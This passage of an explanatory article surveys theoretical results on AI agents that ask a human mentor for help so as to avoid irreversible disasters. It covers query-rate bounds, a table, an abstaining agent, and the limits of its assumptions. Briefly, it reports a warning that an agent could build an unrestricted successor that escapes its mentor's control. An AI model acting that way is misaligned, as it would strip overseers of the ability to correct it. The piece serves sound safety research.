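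3. If it is similar enough, take the action. If not, ask the mentor, do what the mentor would do, and store the answer.

The agent also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

The method assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The added risk is at most a constant L (unrelated to the L in *Golden Handcuffs*) times the distance between the two situations. If L is 1 and the agent acts only within a distance of 0.01, each wrong prediction adds at most one percentage point of risk, so five would add at most five points. A smaller distance limit would reduce the added risk, but the agent would ask more questions.

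Plaut and colleagues prove that the total added risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The risk is lower for longer runs because the agent uses a stricter distance limit from the start, not because the risk shrinks during a run.

The theorem also requires the mentor's behavior to follow a pattern simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting where disasters can't occur. Without this condition, the paper proves that any agent whose rate of questions falls toward zero can be almost certain to cause a disaster, even if its mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

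Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions affect what happens later. In a run of T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows what this implies if we leave out the constants, which could make the figures higher or lower.

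| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question in a run of 1 million | Length of run at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

The formula gives an upper limit, so an agent might ask less often. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions, but they also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

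### Learning with nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor. Their agent can act or abstain. If it abstains, it earns nothing and learns nothing. If it acts, it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount.

This agent can't begin with nothing permitted. It has to know one situation in which acting is worthwhile, and results have to change gradually as situations become less like that one. If every situation it meets is very different from the known one, it has no safe way to learn, and the paper proves that no method can guarantee good results in that case.

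Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary around the safe situation and never acts outside it. It divides the space inside into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. It therefore works like an allowlist outside the boundary and a denylist inside. The agent will make some harmful mistakes within the boundary, but the harm from each is limited.

The distance to the boundary is the natural logarithm of the planned number of steps, which is about 14 for a million steps and 28 for a trillion. This distance doesn't depend on what the agent finds, so the agent's permitted region can only shrink during a run. Liaw and Plaut suggest that a future version could expand the region around cells that turn out to be safe.

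### Do the assumptions hold?

The guarantees that involve a mentor are only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid such a use if no such mentor is available.

A mentor has an easier job than the testers in Anthropic's study, who had to spot dangerous commands. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor only has to know a safe action. There may not always be one, because the mentor has to act in whatever situation earlier actions have created. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that an agent could build a successor without the same restrictions, and that the mentor might be unable to stop it.

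The mentor also has to answer in time, and a low average rate of questions doesn't rule out a backlog like Waymo's during the power cut.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee requires the true model to be among those the agent considers. Including every model that a computer could in principle run meets this requirement but makes the calculations impossible in practice. A smaller set might leave out the true model, as happened with the assistant that learned a dollar limit for refunds.

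Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate their ideal agent. They cite work that has trained pessimism into neural networks in a different context, and say that experiments will have to show whether the balance between safety and performance is good enough for real tasks. The findings on unknown inputs are a reason for doubt, because ordinary networks are often confident about inputs unlike anything in their training, while the ideal agent becomes cautious in new situations.

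Those findings are an even more direct problem for Plaut and colleagues' measure of similarity. Their 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. These normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly rate them as similar. The agent doesn't need to describe situations in full, but it needs accurate distances to earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

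If an agent measured distance using features from the network that barely distinguished dogs from cats, it would treat a dog as a familiar case and act without asking the mentor. The mentor could correct it only when it asked one of its occasional random questions.

### Can the agent do better than its mentor?

One objection is that an agent held to what its mentor would do can never be better than the mentor. This applies most clearly to Plaut and colleagues' agent, which never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers. They prove only that it will do nearly as well as the mentor. They note that Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Her result is stronger, but it assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world.

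Cohen and Hutter reply that their agent sees rewards and can use familiar actions more effectively than the mentor does. In their example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, for an average of 0.75. They prove that the agent will choose the better action more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. For realistic tasks, they argue only informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns.

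Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can also learn from several mentors. It learns to do about as well as whichever mentor is best at each point, so it could outperform them all if they are good at different things.

Neither reply covers results that nobody has achieved before. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so it may not be able to reach outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that those mentors are safe.

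In the shop, staff would therefore have to make the first edit to a closed return. After that, such edits would have a precedent, and the guarantee would no longer prevent the assistant from making them. A fraudulent edit might still be unprecedented, but the guarantee would cover it only if the assistant's models could distinguish it from an honest correction.
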